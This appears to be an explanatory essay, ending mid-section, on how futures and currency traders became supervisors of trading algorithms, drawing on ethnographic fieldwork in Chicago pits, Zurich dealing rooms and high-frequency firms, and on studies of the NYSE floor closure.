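# How traders became supervisors of trading algorithms: what fieldwork in pits, dealing rooms and high-frequency firms shows

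## How did traders become supervisors of algorithms?

For most of the twentieth century, people made every trade on a financial exchange, either face to face on a trading floor or over the telephone. Computer programs now make most of the trades in several large markets, and many traders have become algorithm supervisors, who set up the programs, watch them run and stop them when something goes wrong. Sociologists and anthropologists have followed this change since the 1990s through interviews and ethnography, which means spending time among a group of people, observing their work and asking them about it.

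### Orders, order books and market makers

A trade begins with an order, an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity of shares, a currency, a government bond, or a futures contract, which sets the price today for a deal at a later date. Many orders carry a price limit, such as "buy 100 shares, but pay no more than $20.00 each". If nobody will sell at that price, the order waits in the order book, the exchange's electronic list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. If the highest bid to buy is $20.00 and the lowest offer to sell is $20.02, someone buying immediately pays $20.02 and someone selling immediately gets $20.00.

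The book also helps traders forecast prices. As the sociologist MacKenzie (2016) points out in *A Material Political Economy*, the price is more likely to rise than to fall if bids heavily outnumber offers, so seeing the book is worth money. Until the 2000s, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) reserved that view for its "specialists". Each stock had one specialist, who kept its book, matched buyers with sellers and could trade on his own account if he found no match.

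Market makers continuously offer to buy and to sell, and earn the gap between the two prices, which is two cents a share in the example. They risk losing money to customers who know more than they do. A market maker who buys at $20.00 from someone with early word of bad news may have to sell at $19.50. Market makers therefore need to constantly adjust both prices and their position, which is the quantity they hold at any moment.

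An execution algorithm carries out trades that an investor has already decided to make. It splits a large "parent" order into small "child" orders and feeds them to the market, because a pension fund that tried to sell half a million shares in a single order would give its plan away and push the price down. High-frequency trading (HFT) is fully automated, very fast trading on a firm's own account, usually in many small trades. Most observers put it at around half of all US share trading, according to *Material Signals* (MacKenzie 2018). This figure is an informed estimate, because public data do not show whether a person or a program placed an order.

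Fast trading makes mistakes expensive. On 1 August 2012, dormant code at the US firm Knight Capital was reactivated and generated millions of erroneous orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes (Min and Borch, 2022, *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, concluded that without proper controls inside firms, fast systems can turn a manageable error into an extreme event. One such control, the pre-trade risk control, automatically blocks an order that breaks a set limit, for instance on size, before it reaches the market. Another, the kill switch, cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops its algorithms at once.

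### From the pit to the data centre

In 1989 most financial trading still took place directly between people. Futures traders worked in open-outcry pits, stepped rings on an exchange floor where they dealt face to face by shouting and using hand signals. Screen trading spread in the 1990s, but a person still made each trade with a keyboard and mouse. The use of algorithms grew quickly after 2000. These changes happened at different speeds in different markets.

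Foreign exchange moved to screens early. Banks had dealt with each other by telephone or through voice brokers, whose "squawk boxes" gave client banks a live audio feed of prices. A dealer who used a broker did not know who the other party was when making the deal. If credit limits then ruled that party out, the broker had to find another, which took time, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Electronic Trading and the Australian Foreign Exchange Market* (2011). Reuters had offered electronic messaging for trading since the 1980s. The Bank of Canada (2010) dates Reuters' Dealing 2000-2 system, which streamed live prices, to 1992 and the rival EBS platform to September 1993. By April 2010 the currency market turned over $4.0 trillion a day, and King (2010), writing for the Bank for International Settlements, attributed much of the recent growth to electronic trading, particularly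 algorithmic trading.

Share trading became electronic at different times in different countries. According to the trade publication Markets Media, London went electronic in 1986 and its floor lasted two more weeks. In the United States, almost all share trading needed direct human involvement until the mid-1990s; most of it now happens in five data centres in New Jersey. New rules in the United States in 2005 and in the European Union in 2007 hastened the change by exposing the old exchanges to competition from new trading venues, so the same share had several prices in different places. As Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2016) explain in *Cultures of High-frequency Trading*, people could not compare those prices efficiently, so firms wrote programs to do it. The NYSE kept a floor, but the number of traders there fell from about 5,000 in the early 2000s to fewer than 1,000 by the time of the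 Financial Markets Group's *Why floor trading should be preserved*.

Futures pits declined slowly. By 2010, most participants on Globex, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic system, were already algorithms rather than people with a keyboard and mouse (MacKenzie 2015). Some pits still stayed open until the pandemic shut them in March 2020. In May 2021, the exchange's owner, CME Group, announced that they would not reopen, except for one pit for interest-rate options (CME Group 2021).

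A good part of the bond market has moved to electronic trading without adopting high-frequency trading (HFT). MacKenzie roughly estimates that HFT accounts for around half of trading in the most recently issued US Treasury bonds, very little in older ones, and about a tenth of foreign exchange trading for near-immediate delivery. European government bonds are largely traded electronically, but PERC's *Trading at the Speed of Light*, a review of MacKenzie's 2021 book of that name, reports little or no HFT in them.

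The stages also overlapped within a single trade. By 1990, Automated Trading Desk, an early HFT firm in Charleston, South Carolina, could send its algorithms' orders down a dedicated telephone line to terminals in the NYSE specialists' booths. A specialist could set his terminal to do nothing until he pressed "enter", which let him wait for a moment that suited him. *Markets in Milliseconds*, Pardo-Guerra's history of stock exchange technology, traces automation to a long accumulation of small projects rather than a single device or master plan. Many of these projects were the work of engineers whom few people outside the exchanges noticed. Traders therefore lost the work of making trades gradually, and no single year marks when they became supervisors.

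### The "anti-trader"

In an early attempt to find out what remained, the British government's Foresight project on the future of computer trading commissioned three sociologists to ask people in the business what they did all day. For the resulting report, *Structured interviews of computer-based traders*, Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra (2012) approached more than 60 market participants and completed 14 interviews between October and December 2011, each lasting between 46 and 151 minutes. They recorded and transcribed the interviews, each coded them for recurring themes, and they revised the coding until the themes stopped changing.

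A senior manager at an electronic market-making firm said his systems were generally fully automated, so "we call the traders anti-traders". If the market behaved oddly or part of the system failed, their job was to wind down the firm's position, by selling off or buying back its holdings, until somebody had worked out what was going on. Beunza and colleagues saw this as a reversal of the old occupation, because traders now monitored and stopped the trading they had once done themselves.

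The label is vivid, but it rests on only 14 interviews. Ten of the interviewees held senior management posts in firms that trade by computer or serve those that do. The others were a programmer, a consultant, an expert on market structure and a broker who did not use computer-based trading. None of them had the job title of the people under discussion, though a few ran small funds and worked close to the trading desk. The researchers warned that they had relied on what people told them at one point in time and had not watched anyone work, so the study establishes only how managers in 2011 understood the job.

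"Anti-trader" also covers only part of that job. Put together with the other fieldwork, the interviews suggest five tasks:

1. Configuring means choosing a program and fixing its parameters before it runs. A parameter is a setting that a person can change, such as the program's price gap or its largest allowed position. On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund manager in Kansas City chose parameters that would make an execution algorithm sell 75,000 share-index futures quickly, a sale worth roughly $3.75 billion. US share prices collapsed and rebounded that same afternoon, in the episode now known as the Flash Crash.
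2. Tuning means changing the settings as conditions change, which one hedge fund manager in the Foresight study regarded as the core of the work.
3. Watching takes in the program, the data that feed it and the market around it. Colleagues still help: another interviewee learned of the Flash Crash because traders near him shouted.
4. Stopping means taking the program out of the market, for instance when price data arrive late and the program is working from stale information.
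5. Explaining afterwards means accounting to managers, exchanges or regulators for what the program did. A German law of 2013 requires firms to tag the algorithms behind their trading decisions with a numerical code, which gives officials a particular program to ask about.

Few people do all five. Quants, the researchers who build the statistical models behind trading algorithms, often settle much of the configuration before a trader sees the program, and traders negotiate the rest with quants and programmers. The same job title can therefore cover someone who adjusts settings all morning and someone who changes nothing until an alarm goes off.

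### Three workplaces

How the work is divided depends a good deal on where the trader works. Traders on a bank's dealing desk have clients, who expect a price. *Industry in flux*, a trade press article, describes currency dealers who used to type requests for quotes over the Reuters system and now stream prices to clients continuously while algorithms manage the resulting positions. The article treats this as a strain on the banks as much as a convenience. Other desks in the same bank may have changed far less. Credit default swaps, for example, work like insurance against a company's failure to pay its debts. In 2011 one Foresight interviewee said that even the most active contract on a single company might trade 15 times a day at best. An order book is of little use in a market that quiet, and dealers went on setting the prices themselves.

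Exchange floors that use algorithms are rarer, and the NYSE is the main example. Beunza and Millo (2015), in *Blended Automation*, studied its conversion from 2003 to 2012. The SEC required the exchange to automate in 2006, and management tried to do so while keeping the floor. The first design went badly, and the NYSE lost a great deal of market share. A second design, in 2008, steadied the exchange. This design combines a data centre with a trading floor, and people trade by hand only at the open, at the close and in a crisis. Floor traders there supervise a market as well as a program, because the exchange has long made its specialists responsible for keeping trading orderly.

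Specialist HFT firms trade with their own money and have no outside clients. Nearly all are young and fairly small. Big banks play little part in HFT, especially since regulators curbed their trading on their own account after the financial crisis. Automated Trading Desk started in a makeshift office in a 1950s motel building and at its peak handled almost a tenth of the shares traded in the United States. Researchers know these firms mainly from interviews. MacKenzie interviewed 194 market participants, 54 of them HFT practitioners, and Min and Borch combined 189 interviews with fieldwork inside one algorithmic trading firm.

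### Higher-level control, or nominal control?

Researchers disagree about how the change affected traders' power. Beunza and colleagues describe a shift to "higher-level control", in which traders no longer make each trade themselves but have a say over the settings that govern thousands of trades. On this view, an algorithm supervisor is more like a manager than a spectator. A cap on a program's position, for example, applies to every order the program sends, including those sent too fast for anyone to see.

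Others doubt that traders have much control over the algorithms. Lange and colleagues write that people in HFT often lose control of their own tools, and ask how a trader can be held responsible for what a program does in a place the trader cannot enter. Speed is one reason for doubt. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said in 2016 that an HFT algorithm had to respond to the simpler signals in under a millionth of a second. Min and Borch add that automated markets are tightly coupled, meaning one system's output feeds straight into the next, so people have little time to intervene. In The Conversation's *Financial trading bots have fascinating similarities to people*, the sociologist Christian Borch reports that programmers also admit their algorithms behave unpredictably once they interact with other firms' algorithms.

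Both positions have weaknesses. "Higher-level control" summarises managers' accounts of their own firms, which they have reason to describe as under control. The passage from Lange and colleagues, in which they mostly raise questions, comes from the introduction to a collection of articles. Speed alone does not show that people have lost control, because they can limit what a program can do without approving each trade. The unpredictability of markets is also a weaker objection than it seems, because traders in the pits could not predict the crowd either.

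The two views differ on the value of residual discretion, the choices left to the trader once an algorithm makes the individual trades. A trader who sets the limits, notices trouble early and has the authority to withdraw the program has given up very little of importance. But if a quant has already set the limits and the firm discourages anyone from interfering with a running program, the trader's control is mainly formal.

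## What did traders know from being in the pit?

In an open-outcry pit, futures traders noticed trouble partly by watching and listening to the people around them. Sociologists call this knowledge embodied, meaning that people acquire it through their senses and often cannot put it into words. An algorithm supervisor lacks most of it. How much that matters depends on whether traders learned anything in the pit that they could not have learned from prices alone.

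### Reading a crowd

When MacKenzie visited the Chicago Board of Trade in November 1999, its pits held well over a thousand people. He describes them in his London Review of Books review of Caitlin Zaloom's *Out of the Pits* (2006), an anthropologist's account of the move from pits to screens. Traders turned a palm outwards to offer to sell or inwards to bid to buy, and used their fingers to show the quantity and the last digits of the price. The top step belonged to brokers with large customer orders and to experienced traders with enough money to take those orders on. No rule kept novices off it, but the regulars shoved back anyone who climbed up too soon.

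Traders also picked up signs that nobody meant to give. Fidgeting suggested fear, as did a voice that went from what Zaloom calls "controlled loud" to "panic loud". When a broker who worked for a big, predictable customer arrived, traders could guess at the orders to come. They also learned from the noise of the whole pit, though it wasn't a reliable sign. On the morning of MacKenzie's visit, a huge roar came from the Treasury bond futures pit because a trader had started throwing the lid of a plastic tub like a frisbee.

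A futures trader told Zaloom that he could not explain the work and asked whether she could start at the Board of Trade on Monday. She worked as a runner, carrying paper orders to the pits, and found that much of a trader's skill was self-control. Someone who had just lost the price of a car had to carry on as if the money had no other use. One veteran told her that a successful trader has to "love to lose money", because regular small losses made losing familiar. Traders in the pit were constantly reading each other, and they helped to enforce this discipline. They described someone who clung irrationally to a position as "married" to it, and might hum the wedding march at him.

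Harrington (2008), who reviewed Zaloom's book for the *American Journal of Sociology*, complained that it gave almost no information about method. She had to infer from scattered clues that Zaloom probably began fieldwork in Chicago in the summer of 1998 and in London in the autumn of 2000, and she could not establish when it ended. Without this information, it is hard to judge how widely the book's observations hold.

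In London, Zaloom trained as a screen trader at a firm she calls Perkins Silver. The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) had just closed its floor, and some of its traders had joined the firm. One of them, Freddie, estimated that 40% of his friends from the floor had tried screen trading and that about 85% of those had already quit. The most he had made in a month on the screen was £800. Joshua Geller, who trained the recruits, thought that 5 to 10% of pit traders would manage the change.

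These figures are guesses, and no longer seeing and hearing the pit is only one possible reason for the failures. A floor trader who moved to a screen also lost his place on the steps and the brokers who used to bring him orders.

### Rhythm

Zaloom describes the pit trader's body as an instrument for taking in market numbers and delivering them to others. In *Markets, Bodies, Rhythms*, Borch, Bondo Hansen and Lange (2015) develop this idea using the French theorist Henri Lefebvre's proposal to study society through its rhythms, with one's own body as the metronome. They argue that pit traders tried to merge their own rhythm with the market's. The traders Zaloom studied called this state being "in the zone" and believed it let them sense how prices naturally rose and fell.

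Even in the heyday of the pits, some people thought the bodily feel of a market was as likely to mislead a trader as to inform him. Investment manuals of the 1920s and 1930s warned that a crowd's excitement was contagious and told speculators to keep their distance. One author advised readers to write down price movements with pad and pencil so that they could follow the market without being carried along.

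To describe those early pits, Borch and colleagues rely on Frank Norris's novel *The Pit* (1903), in which a broker's clerk feels the market move almost at his fingertips. They defend the choice by arguing that popular stories and real markets influence each other. Even if they do, a novelist's description is poor evidence of what traders perceived. A trader who feels in tune with a market may still predict it badly.

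Borch and colleagues have better evidence on high-frequency trading. They interviewed 22 current or former high-frequency traders and more than 40 other people in the business, and followed a Wall Street firm for six weeks in spring 2014. One trader there mostly ignored the screens that showed the order book and watched six others showing his algorithms, their code and various graphs. Borch and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders tune their bodies to their algorithms, and only indirectly to the market.

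Traders had alerts on their phones and broke off interviews to check on a program. The futures market they traded was open 23 hours a day, so they worked in shifts, and falling asleep was fairly common among night traders. Some took substances to keep going. A former technology chief at one firm sometimes shut systems down without warning to teach new staff to stay calm when they failed.

Borch and colleagues' observation about attention is convincing, at least for the traders they followed. But they use "tuning" for two different things. Pit traders used their bodies to gather information about other people. High-frequency traders have to stay awake and close to the machine to do their job, but doing so doesn't tell them where prices are going. The researchers accept part of this point, conceding that algorithms interact far too quickly for anyone to sense.

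### Did the noise mean anything?

Coval and Shumway, in *Is Sound Just Noise?* (2001), tested one piece of pit knowledge by asking whether changes in the noise helped to predict price movements. They recorded the Board of Trade's Treasury bond pit, where more than 400 people traded, with a microphone on top of a 20-foot tower. The recordings cover 46 trading days between May and September 1998, with a gap of about six weeks caused by a laptop setting. Their test allowed for recent price changes, trading volume, moves in share-index futures and the time of day.

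The noise of the pit helped slightly in predicting larger price moves, but it gave no useful indication of whether prices would rise or fall. Prices made a net move of two ticks or more in only 3.7% of the 17,590 minutes in the sample, a tick being the smallest price step the exchange allows. If the pit had become louder by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the noise usually varied, the chance of such a move in the next minute rose from 3.70% to 4.33%. By the same equation, a more typical minute-to-minute increase in noise would raise it only to about 4.15%. The effect lasted about two minutes.

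Customers' orders also moved the price more after loud spells. A typical surplus of customer buying raised the price by 0.153 ticks after a loud minute, against 0.11 ticks otherwise. The share of trading done for customers rose by only about half a percentage point after a loud minute, and Coval and Shumway found only moderate support for the idea that noise reflects traders' eagerness to unload their positions.

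A trader who expected a big move after every loud minute would have been wrong more than 95% of the time. But a market maker has to decide every few seconds how wide a gap to quote between buying and selling prices, so even a weak warning of more volatile trading is useful. The trade times came from handwritten cards and many were rounded, but the results hardly changed when Coval and Shumway shifted the sound data by a minute or left out the minutes around scheduled news.

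The microphone readings show that the noise contained information, but not that traders used it. As evidence that they did, Coval and Shumway point to what happened in 1997, when the Board of Trade moved to a new building. The pit for ten-year Treasury notes, which had been next to the bond pit, was now 25 feet away. Its traders complained that they had less "feel" for what was happening in bonds. The exchange gave them monitors with live video from inside the bond pit, but nobody used them. This fits the idea that traders missed the sound, though they may have been too busy to look at another screen.

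### The floor closes in New York

The pandemic provided a much larger test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020), the NYSE's owner announced on 18 March 2020 that it would close the trading floor because several employees had tested positive for COVID-19. Floor trading stopped on 23 March, while electronic trading continued.

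In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) measured how trading in the affected stocks changed after the trading floor closed and subtracted the change in a control group over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes any shock that hit both groups equally, which was essential because the pandemic was upsetting every market that month. They found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Pricing errors, the temporary departures of a share's price from its underlying value, grew by 2 to 6% (University at Buffalo, 2023).

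The floor later reopened in two partial steps, and Brogaard and colleagues used the differences between them to look for a cause. They conclude that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

The effect is real but modest, since the 2 to 6% is a percentage of the error, not of the share price. If the pandemic hit the NYSE's companies differently from those in the control group, the estimated effect of the floor would wrongly include some of that difference. Roesch's second explanation is that clients give floor brokers some latitude in how they buy and sell, which depends more on trust and discretion than on seeing and hearing. By 2020 the NYSE's floor traders also worked alongside algorithms, so the result doesn't measure what a 1990s futures pit was worth.

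*Vestigial Tails?*, a paper in *Management Science*, uses the same closure to study the closing auction, which sets the day's final price, and its conclusion is less favourable to the floor. The NYSE, unlike its rival Nasdaq, accepts late orders for the auction through its floor brokers. Price changes in the NYSE auction were more likely to reverse afterwards, which suggests that late orders had moved prices away from their proper level. Both studies could be right, because the floor may improve trading overall but distort the day's final price.

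In May 2020, the NYSE published a study claiming that floor traders saved investors millions of dollars a day, especially around the close. The exchange had an obvious interest in that finding. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reported the study and added that the closure had not significantly reduced the NYSE's market share.

### Who benefited from knowing?

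Floor knowledge was valuable partly because other people did not have it. An earlier version of *Vestigial Tails?* points to a large change in the expected closing price at 3:55 p.m., when the published figures begin to include floor brokers' orders. Until then, traders elsewhere know less about supply and demand in the auction. Getting onto the floor was also expensive. MacKenzie found that in the 1990s even a sophisticated firm such as Automated Trading Desk had to buy an NYSE membership or pay steep fees to a firm that had one.

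Pit trading also depended on favours. A broker was supposed to deal with the first trader who shouted the best price, but he could easily ignore someone he disliked. A trader might knowingly take a losing trade to help a broker fill a customer's order, confident that the broker would bring him better trades later. Just before the close, a friendly broker might signal with a small hand movement whether he would mostly be buying or selling for customers. Spotting the signal took skill in reading body language, but the trader who did so was also profiting from what customers had told their broker in confidence.

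People got into the pits through family and friends. Many traders had fathers or uncles there, and nearly all were men. The managers of Perkins Silver had learned their trade in Chicago and believed that its cliques shut out people who would have traded well, so in London they recruited women and graduates from ethnic minorities. But exclusion continued after the pits closed, and Borch and colleagues had still not met a female high-frequency trader when they published.

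The closeness of the pits discouraged traders from denying deals they had made. Each party wrote down its own record of a deal, and in the late 1990s clerks at the Board of Trade typically found discrepancies in 5 to 10% of cases, so a trader could have denied a deal that was going badly. Few did, because the others would have stopped trading with them. Traders also kept strangers out by ignoring them.

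### Lost, moved or obsolete

Some of this knowledge stopped being useful. Hand signals, a carrying voice and platform heels helped only where traders competed for a broker's attention. At any given price, an electronic exchange fills the earliest order first, so a trader gains nothing by looking eager. Knowing who would honour a spoken deal matters much less when the exchange's computer matches the trade.

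Traders found other ways to get some of the information they had in the pit. People who trade very large amounts still want to know who is on the other side, and they often use telephone brokers to find out. At Perkins Silver, a loudspeaker carried bids and offers from the Chicago bond pit into the London dealing room, sometimes with the name of a bank, and the traders joked about how predictably Merrill Lynch was selling. They also learned to find clues in the changing numbers on their screens, a skill that Zaloom (2003), in *Ambiguous Numbers*, compares with reading numbers in the pit. Programs may now use some of the cues that people once did, since a computer can count electronic messages far better than a person can. Harris and Saad (2014), in *The Sound of Silence*, tested whether the traffic in these messages predicts very short-term market moves, as pit noise had done.

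Traders do seem to have lost the direct perception of other traders' fear. In a draft of his review, *Humming the Wedding March*, MacKenzie mentions that traders can install software that turns the pace of trading into simulated pit noise, but that it can seem too poor a substitute. A good reason for this is that the software generates the noise from market activity, whereas Coval and Shumway's microphone picked up information that recent prices and volumes did not contain.

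Markets can improve despite this loss. After US crude oil futures went electronic in 2006, financial institutions traded far more of them. Raman, Robe and Yadav (2017) found that this narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and reduced pricing errors. Their study doesn't measure the harm from losing the old traders, but it shows that wider access can bring large gains.

German government bond futures traded for some years both in LIFFE's pit and on a German electronic exchange, which allows a direct comparison. Coval and Shumway cite research by Breedon and Holland (1998), who found that the gap between buying and selling prices was generally narrower on the electronic exchange. But trading tended to shift towards the pit when prices became volatile.

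## How do dealers read a market on screens?

Futures traders lost a crowd they could see and hear when they moved to screens, but currency dealers in banks had never had one. Until the 1970s they worked by telephone and telex, a network of linked teleprinters, and often waited for an operator to put through an overseas call. Prices differed from place to place, so dealers spent most of their time finding out "where the market was", meaning who would deal and at what price.

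*Traders' Engagement with Markets* (Knorr Cetina and Bruegger, 2002) describes how screens ended that search in two steps. In 1973 Reuters launched Monitor, a computer service that displayed news and rough prices, though dealers still had to telephone or telex to make a deal. In 1981 Reuters added dealing on the screen itself, after which a deal took two to four seconds.

*Global Microstructures* (2002), by the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina and the former trader Urs Bruegger, draws on fieldwork at three banks in Zurich, most of it at one of the world's leading currency-dealing banks. For 12 months in 1996, Bruegger spent 60% of his time on trading-floor activities at that bank. From May 1997 the two observed the floor together for 36 full days, and they recorded 90 interviews of about an hour and a half each. They also analysed 100 transcripts of typed conversations, which banks store automatically.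 Participants decided which transcripts to release, so the collection may not be typical. A second bank, which they used as a check, worked in the same way.

### Five screens and a room to listen to

A currency dealer in Zurich sat in a row of 6 to 12 desks and had up to five screens. *The Market as an Object of Attachment* (Knorr Cetina and Bruegger, 2000) describes the contents of these screens as three rings, with the most closely watched information in the middle.

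The innermost ring held prices at which the dealer could trade at once. One screen showed the EBS electronic broker, which sorted orders from banks and displayed the best bids and offers. Another ran the Reuters dealing system, on which other banks typed requests for a price. The second ring held prices that banks posted only to show interest, the dealer's own position, his profit or loss so far, and whatever news mattered that day. The outer ring held other headlines and commentary.

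The bank's staff around the world also posted what they saw on an internal bulletin board. One morning's entries included a rumour from Tokyo that the French central bank was already in the market, and a note from Singapore that the desk had bought 50 million dollars for a German bank.

While watching their screens, dealers also listened to colleagues' exclamations, salespeople's shouted requests and a broker calling prices over an intercom. These sounds carried information that the screens often lacked. One trader called a salesperson's shout "100% transparent", because he knew which bank wanted a price and for what amount. A bulletin-board entry about a purchase for a Scandinavian client gave him the currencies and the amount, but neither the price nor the client's name.

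The room therefore mattered even though the trading was electronic. *Tools of the Trade* (2004), by Beunza and Stark, is an ethnography of a Wall Street trading room that practised a different kind of trading, arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences between related assets or markets. MacKenzie credits them with showing that a trading room's layout influences electronic trading. They admired the Zurich research but objected that sociologists had been studying one component of modern finance at a time, although formulas, data, computers and networks had changed trading together.

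Evidence from the Zurich floor supports their emphasis on the dealing room. When several requests arrived at once, senior and junior dealers shared the work of answering them. A dealer who stepped out asked somebody else to watch the market. Together, the dealers noticed more than any one of them could from his own screens.

### A deal in twenty seconds

On 25 November 1996, a dealer at a large bank in London bought 10 million US dollars from the Zurich bank. The two men typed very little:

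1. The London dealer asked for a price in 10 million dollars against Swiss francs. His bank and location appeared on the Zurich screen, but he did not say whether he wanted to buy or sell.
2. The Zurich dealer typed "6267". Both men knew the digits in front, so this meant that he would buy dollars at 1.4062 francs and sell them at 1.4067.
3. The London dealer typed "67", which committed him to buying at 1.4067.
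4. A preprogrammed closing sequence confirmed the amount, the settlement date and the account for the francs.

All this took 20 seconds or less. On a deal of that size, the gap between the two prices was worth 5,000 francs.

Each step followed a rule. The caller hid whether he wanted to buy or sell because a dealer who guessed it could move the price against him. The dealer had to quote prices for both buying and selling, and his quote bound him for about two seconds unless he pressed a key to interrupt. Neither side could haggle. An informal code also expected dealers to answer fast, keep the gap between the two prices narrow and quote even when they stood to lose. There were hardly any legal sanctions, so dealers enforced the rules by complaining and, in bad cases, by ending the relationship.

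About two hours later, a caller in Milan asked for a price on 5 million dollars, received a quote of 63 to 64, and went silent. The Zurich dealer angrily reminded him that this was spot trading, the immediate exchange of currencies, where callers answer at once. The caller apologised, blamed a customer who could not decide, and released the dealer from the quote. When he asked again, the quote was 62 to 63, and he sold. The dealers calculated that the wait cost 500 francs.

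In such exchanges, a dealer could tell from a big hedge fund's request that the price might be about to move. Once the fund had chosen to buy or sell, he also knew something about its position before most of the market did.

Dealers who were friends told each other more. That afternoon, a London dealer at a large American bank broke the usual rule by announcing that he wanted to sell 15 million dollars. The Zurich dealer, who had just warned him that the dollar was slipping, gave him a single price. He then volunteered that his own floor was buying about 150 million German marks against francs, and that he thought the mark was close to its peak. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger interpret such tips as gifts for which dealers expected information in return.

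Conversations between these friends make the best transcripts, but dealers who traded through EBS usually didn't know the person on the other side. EBS's share of deals had grown since the introduction of the euro. The researchers could not say what proportion of trading depended on long-standing contacts.

### Present without being there

Knorr Cetina and Bruegger call the relationship between the two dealers "response presence", meaning that people can react to each other in real time without being in the same place. The caller in Milan was present in this sense because the Zurich dealer noticed his silence within seconds and told him off for it.

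Their second idea is about the market itself. They borrow the philosopher Edmund Husserl's word "appresentation" for the way a screen brings near something distant that nobody could otherwise see. They argue that because dealers make their trades on the screen, it doesn't depict a market that exists elsewhere in the way a weather map depicts weather.

The screens also gave dealers a common object to watch. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger compare this to an example from the social theorist Alfred Schutz, in which two people watch a bird in flight. Each can tell that the other is watching, so they share the experience without knowing each other's thoughts. Currency dealers in different cities likewise saw the same prices, and the same economic announcements at scheduled times. A dealer reading a new figure could assume that his rivals had just read it too, and could start working out what they would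 do.

One trader described how he read the market. If he held dollars, believed that most other traders did too, and saw that the dollar was not rising, he expected it to fall. The first person to sell would be selling to people who already had too many dollars, and they would soon sell too. He called this looking for where the market "hurts". His screen did not show whether other traders were worried, so he inferred it from the dollar's failure to rise.

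Futures traders made similar inferences. Zaloom stresses in *Ambiguous Numbers* that pits and screens both present the market in numbers but arrange them differently. In the pit, traders could hear and see the people who shouted and signalled the numbers. On a screen, they had to work out from the changing figures who might be trading and what those people wanted.

Other traders can exploit this habit. Lange and colleagues discuss the British trader Navinder Singh Sarao, whom prosecutors accused of using a program to place orders and cancel them before anyone could trade against them. He later pleaded guilty. The orders stayed visible just long enough to change what others expected the price to do. Traders watching the screen read the figures correctly but drew the wrong conclusion about the person who had placed the orders.

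Dealers also believed that they read the market better with money at stake. The chief options trader in Zurich said that he could feel the market becoming nervous, and that someone who had been away found this feeling very hard to recover. A trader told the sociologist Mitchel Abolafia, whose fieldwork on Wall Street included bond dealers, that you could not know whether you would make it as a trader until you had taken a position home and woken up to a loss (quoted in Knorr Cetina and Bruegger). These accounts explain why dealers watched so intently, but they don't establish that a dealer with the feeling forecast prices any better than one without it.

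The best-known claim from Zurich, that traders treat the market as a "lifeform", needs similar caution. The word came from a trader who speculated for the bank and also called the market a "greater being". Another experienced trader, asked what the market was, answered "everything", from central banks to the Malaysian prime minister. At other times traders used "the market" to mean the current price. The metaphor captures how absorbed the traders were, but the evidence for it comes from a few conversations. In one of them, the interviewer herself suggested that the market might be "a third thing".

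### When a program gives the price

Knorr Cetina returned to trading screens in *What if the Screens Went Black?: The Coming of Software Agents* (2016). The essay opens by describing how the screens project urgency, speed and power, which makes people want to join in. This has no effect on software agents, programs that trade without waiting for a person, because they take in prices as data. If the screens had gone black in Zurich in the 1990s, dealers would have had to pick up the telephone, whereas today an algorithm may carry on trading while nobody can see what it is doing.

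When a program handles each side of the same dollar deal, no caller hesitates, apologises or passes on a tip. The dealer's program quotes and sells before he could read the request, so he learns of the deal from a list of completed trades and a change in his position.

Suppose the program keeps selling dollars at 1.4067. A large buyer may have arrived, so the price is likely to rise and the program should quote higher. Or the program's price data may be late, so it is selling too cheaply and somebody should stop it. The trader sees the same run of sales in both cases. To tell them apart, he needs to know what prices the program is receiving, which he can't learn by reading other dealers, however skilled he is at it.

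Part of the supervisor's screen space now goes to the algorithm. The Wall Street trader whom Borch and colleagues followed, with his six screens of code, graphs and algorithms, is an extreme case. A bank dealer who streams automatic quotes to clients still has customers to think about, but he too has to read the market partly through what his own program has bought and sold. A sudden burst of trades can be his first sign of a change in the market, before the news reports it, or of a fault in the program.

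Lange and colleagues write that people in high-frequency trading have "reduced access to market" because so many systems stand between them and it. In *Why would you buy an electric car on Jetski Friday?*, Souleles follows a conversation among options market makers as they decide how to price options on Tesla shares, and concludes that automation has left them estranged from the market they make their living from. These traders still argued about a price together, as dealers in a room always have, but they had less sense of whom, or what, they were trading against.

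Machine-learning trading systems derive their own rules from data, which makes it harder for supervisors to work out why a system trades as it does. A screen can list everything such a system has bought without showing the reason. According to the University of Copenhagen (2026), Christian Borch's book *Trading Beyond Understanding*, based on more than 200 interviews, describes systems that are becoming opaque even to their designers.

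### More to see, or only what someone chose to show?

Screens give a richer view to anyone who needs to compare many prices at once, and the case for them is strongest in currencies. In 1996 a currency dealer could see prices from several continents, his own running profit and the history of a price together, whereas earlier dealers had to collect foreign prices one call at a time. Even a pit trader saw and heard little beyond his own part of the floor.

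Knorr Cetina and Bruegger claim that the market exists only on screen. The objection is that a screen shows only what somebody decided to put there. They partly concede this, writing that screens in some respects "fail and misrepresent" the market, which is hard to reconcile with their claim. They try to reconcile the two by noting that people outside a particular bank, trading floor or type of deal often could not see the trades made within it. It would be more accurate to say that the market existed across thousands of screens and that nobody saw all of them.

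The people who design the displays are only some of those who decide what traders see. One of MacKenzie's interviewees compared market data to game pieces that someone puts on the table. MacKenzie replies that some pieces never reach the table, because exchanges, trading firms and regulators fight over who may see what. In the pit, too, a trader's view depended on which step he could hold.

But people in the pit also gave things away without meaning to, for example by fidgeting or sounding panicked. Dealers could still pick up a little of this when they typed to each other. The Zurich dealer could tell from the silence in Milan that the caller was not ready to deal, though he learned why only when the caller apologised. Once programs deal with each other, such a pause is more likely to come from a slow connection than from a nervous client.

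Traders' options for filling gaps in the display have also changed. When the bulletin board left out a price or a buyer's name, a Zurich dealer could ask across the room or ring a contact. If an algorithm supervisor's screen leaves out the age of the prices his program is using, a contact at another bank can't help him, and he can find out only if someone in his own firm thought to record it.

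## Which decisions stay with a trader who runs an algorithm?

A supervisor who suspects that an algorithm is quoting badly usually can't correct individual trades, because they are over before he sees them. But he can change the settings for future trades. A small example shows what each setting does and its side effects.

### An invented market maker

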